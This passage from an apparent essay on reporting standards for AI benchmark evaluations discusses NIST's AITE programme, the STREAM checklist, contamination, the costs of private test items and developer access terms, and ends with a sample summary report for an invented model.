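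NIST has also begun testing systems itself. In July 2026, it published a road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that keeps its test data out of developers' reach (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, and developers submit models. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The first tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and NIST warns that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones (NIST, *FAQs*).

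AITE addresses the entry on private items more directly than any written guideline can. For each result, NIST promises to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. The road map does not list the harness, the test version or the number of models a developer has submitted. The number of submissions matters because a developer who submits many variants and advertises the best one reintroduces the winner's curse, even if nobody has seen the test data.

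*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what developers should disclose about their own benchmark tests for chemical and biological misuse. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include reporting the exact model version, the grader, the number of runs, results under alternative conditions and a human baseline. It also requires developers to state what results would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

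Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. None of the reports included concrete falsification conditions, an example question or full details of how the developer elicited the model's best performance. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were detailed, so others at the time were probably worse.

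STREAM's summary checklist has no question about contamination. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could satisfy the whole checklist with a score from a leaked benchmark. Neither that checklist nor the AITE road map mentions linking error or retesting old systems. This omission matters more for AITE, whose collection of tests is meant to grow for years, than for a report on one model.

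### Objections to longer reports

The first objection is that the reporting list demands too much time and money. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Human reviewers check the runs flagged for possible cheating. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) acknowledge in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, that documentation uses staff time and can delay a release, though it can also save work later. But much of the list takes little effort. Software can record versions, settings and the number of configurations, and an evaluator who does not know whether items have leaked can write "unknown". Creating fresh items and retesting old systems are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for results that will support an important decision.

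Keeping test items secret makes it harder to report everything on the list. Publishing private items would destroy their value, and some questions about biology or chemistry could help people cause harm. Reed and colleagues suggest releasing a single example, which gives readers an idea of the test while keeping the rest private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the report. An evaluator can also publish whether each answer was marked right or wrong, using coded item numbers. Readers can then refit the statistical model, but they can't find badly written questions.

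Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, and a statement from one trusted body only partly makes up for that. The errors that Epoch AI had to correct in FrontierMath show how much can be wrong with expert-written questions. One remedy is for evaluators to publish each set of questions when they retire it, so that outsiders can at least check old results.

Evaluators may also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI let METR see GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Disclosing these terms helps readers judge a published report, but they still can't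 learn from it whether a developer blocked other reports.

Finally, a report with ten kinds of information may be too long for anyone to use. Amironesei and Dunietz list this as a trade-off between informative and comprehensible documents. Reuel and colleagues deal with it by presenting the same records in one view for researchers and another for policy readers. They also designed their format to remain useful when some fields are empty. A short summary can work if it includes the assumptions that most affect the estimate.

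### A model report

The summary below describes an invented system and reuses the counts from the earlier example of old and fresh items. A full report would also include the item-level answers, the predictive checks and the code.

> We tested Kestrel-2 on school physics problems (test version 3, harness 1.4, grader 2.0, September 2026), using one configuration chosen beforehand. At the first attempt, it solved 120 of 200 private problems (60%, 95% interval 53–67%) and 1,410 of 2,000 public problems (70.5%). Kestrel-1, retested on the same private problems, solved 104 (52%). We assume that both sets are equally hard, that between 0 and 40% of the public problems leaked, with every share equally likely, and that Kestrel-2 solves 95% of leaked problems. The combined estimate is then 61% (55–67%). Proof that at most 20% of the public problems leaked would raise it to about 65%, and evidence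 that the private problems are harder than the public ones would also raise it. A new harness or grader would require retesting both systems.
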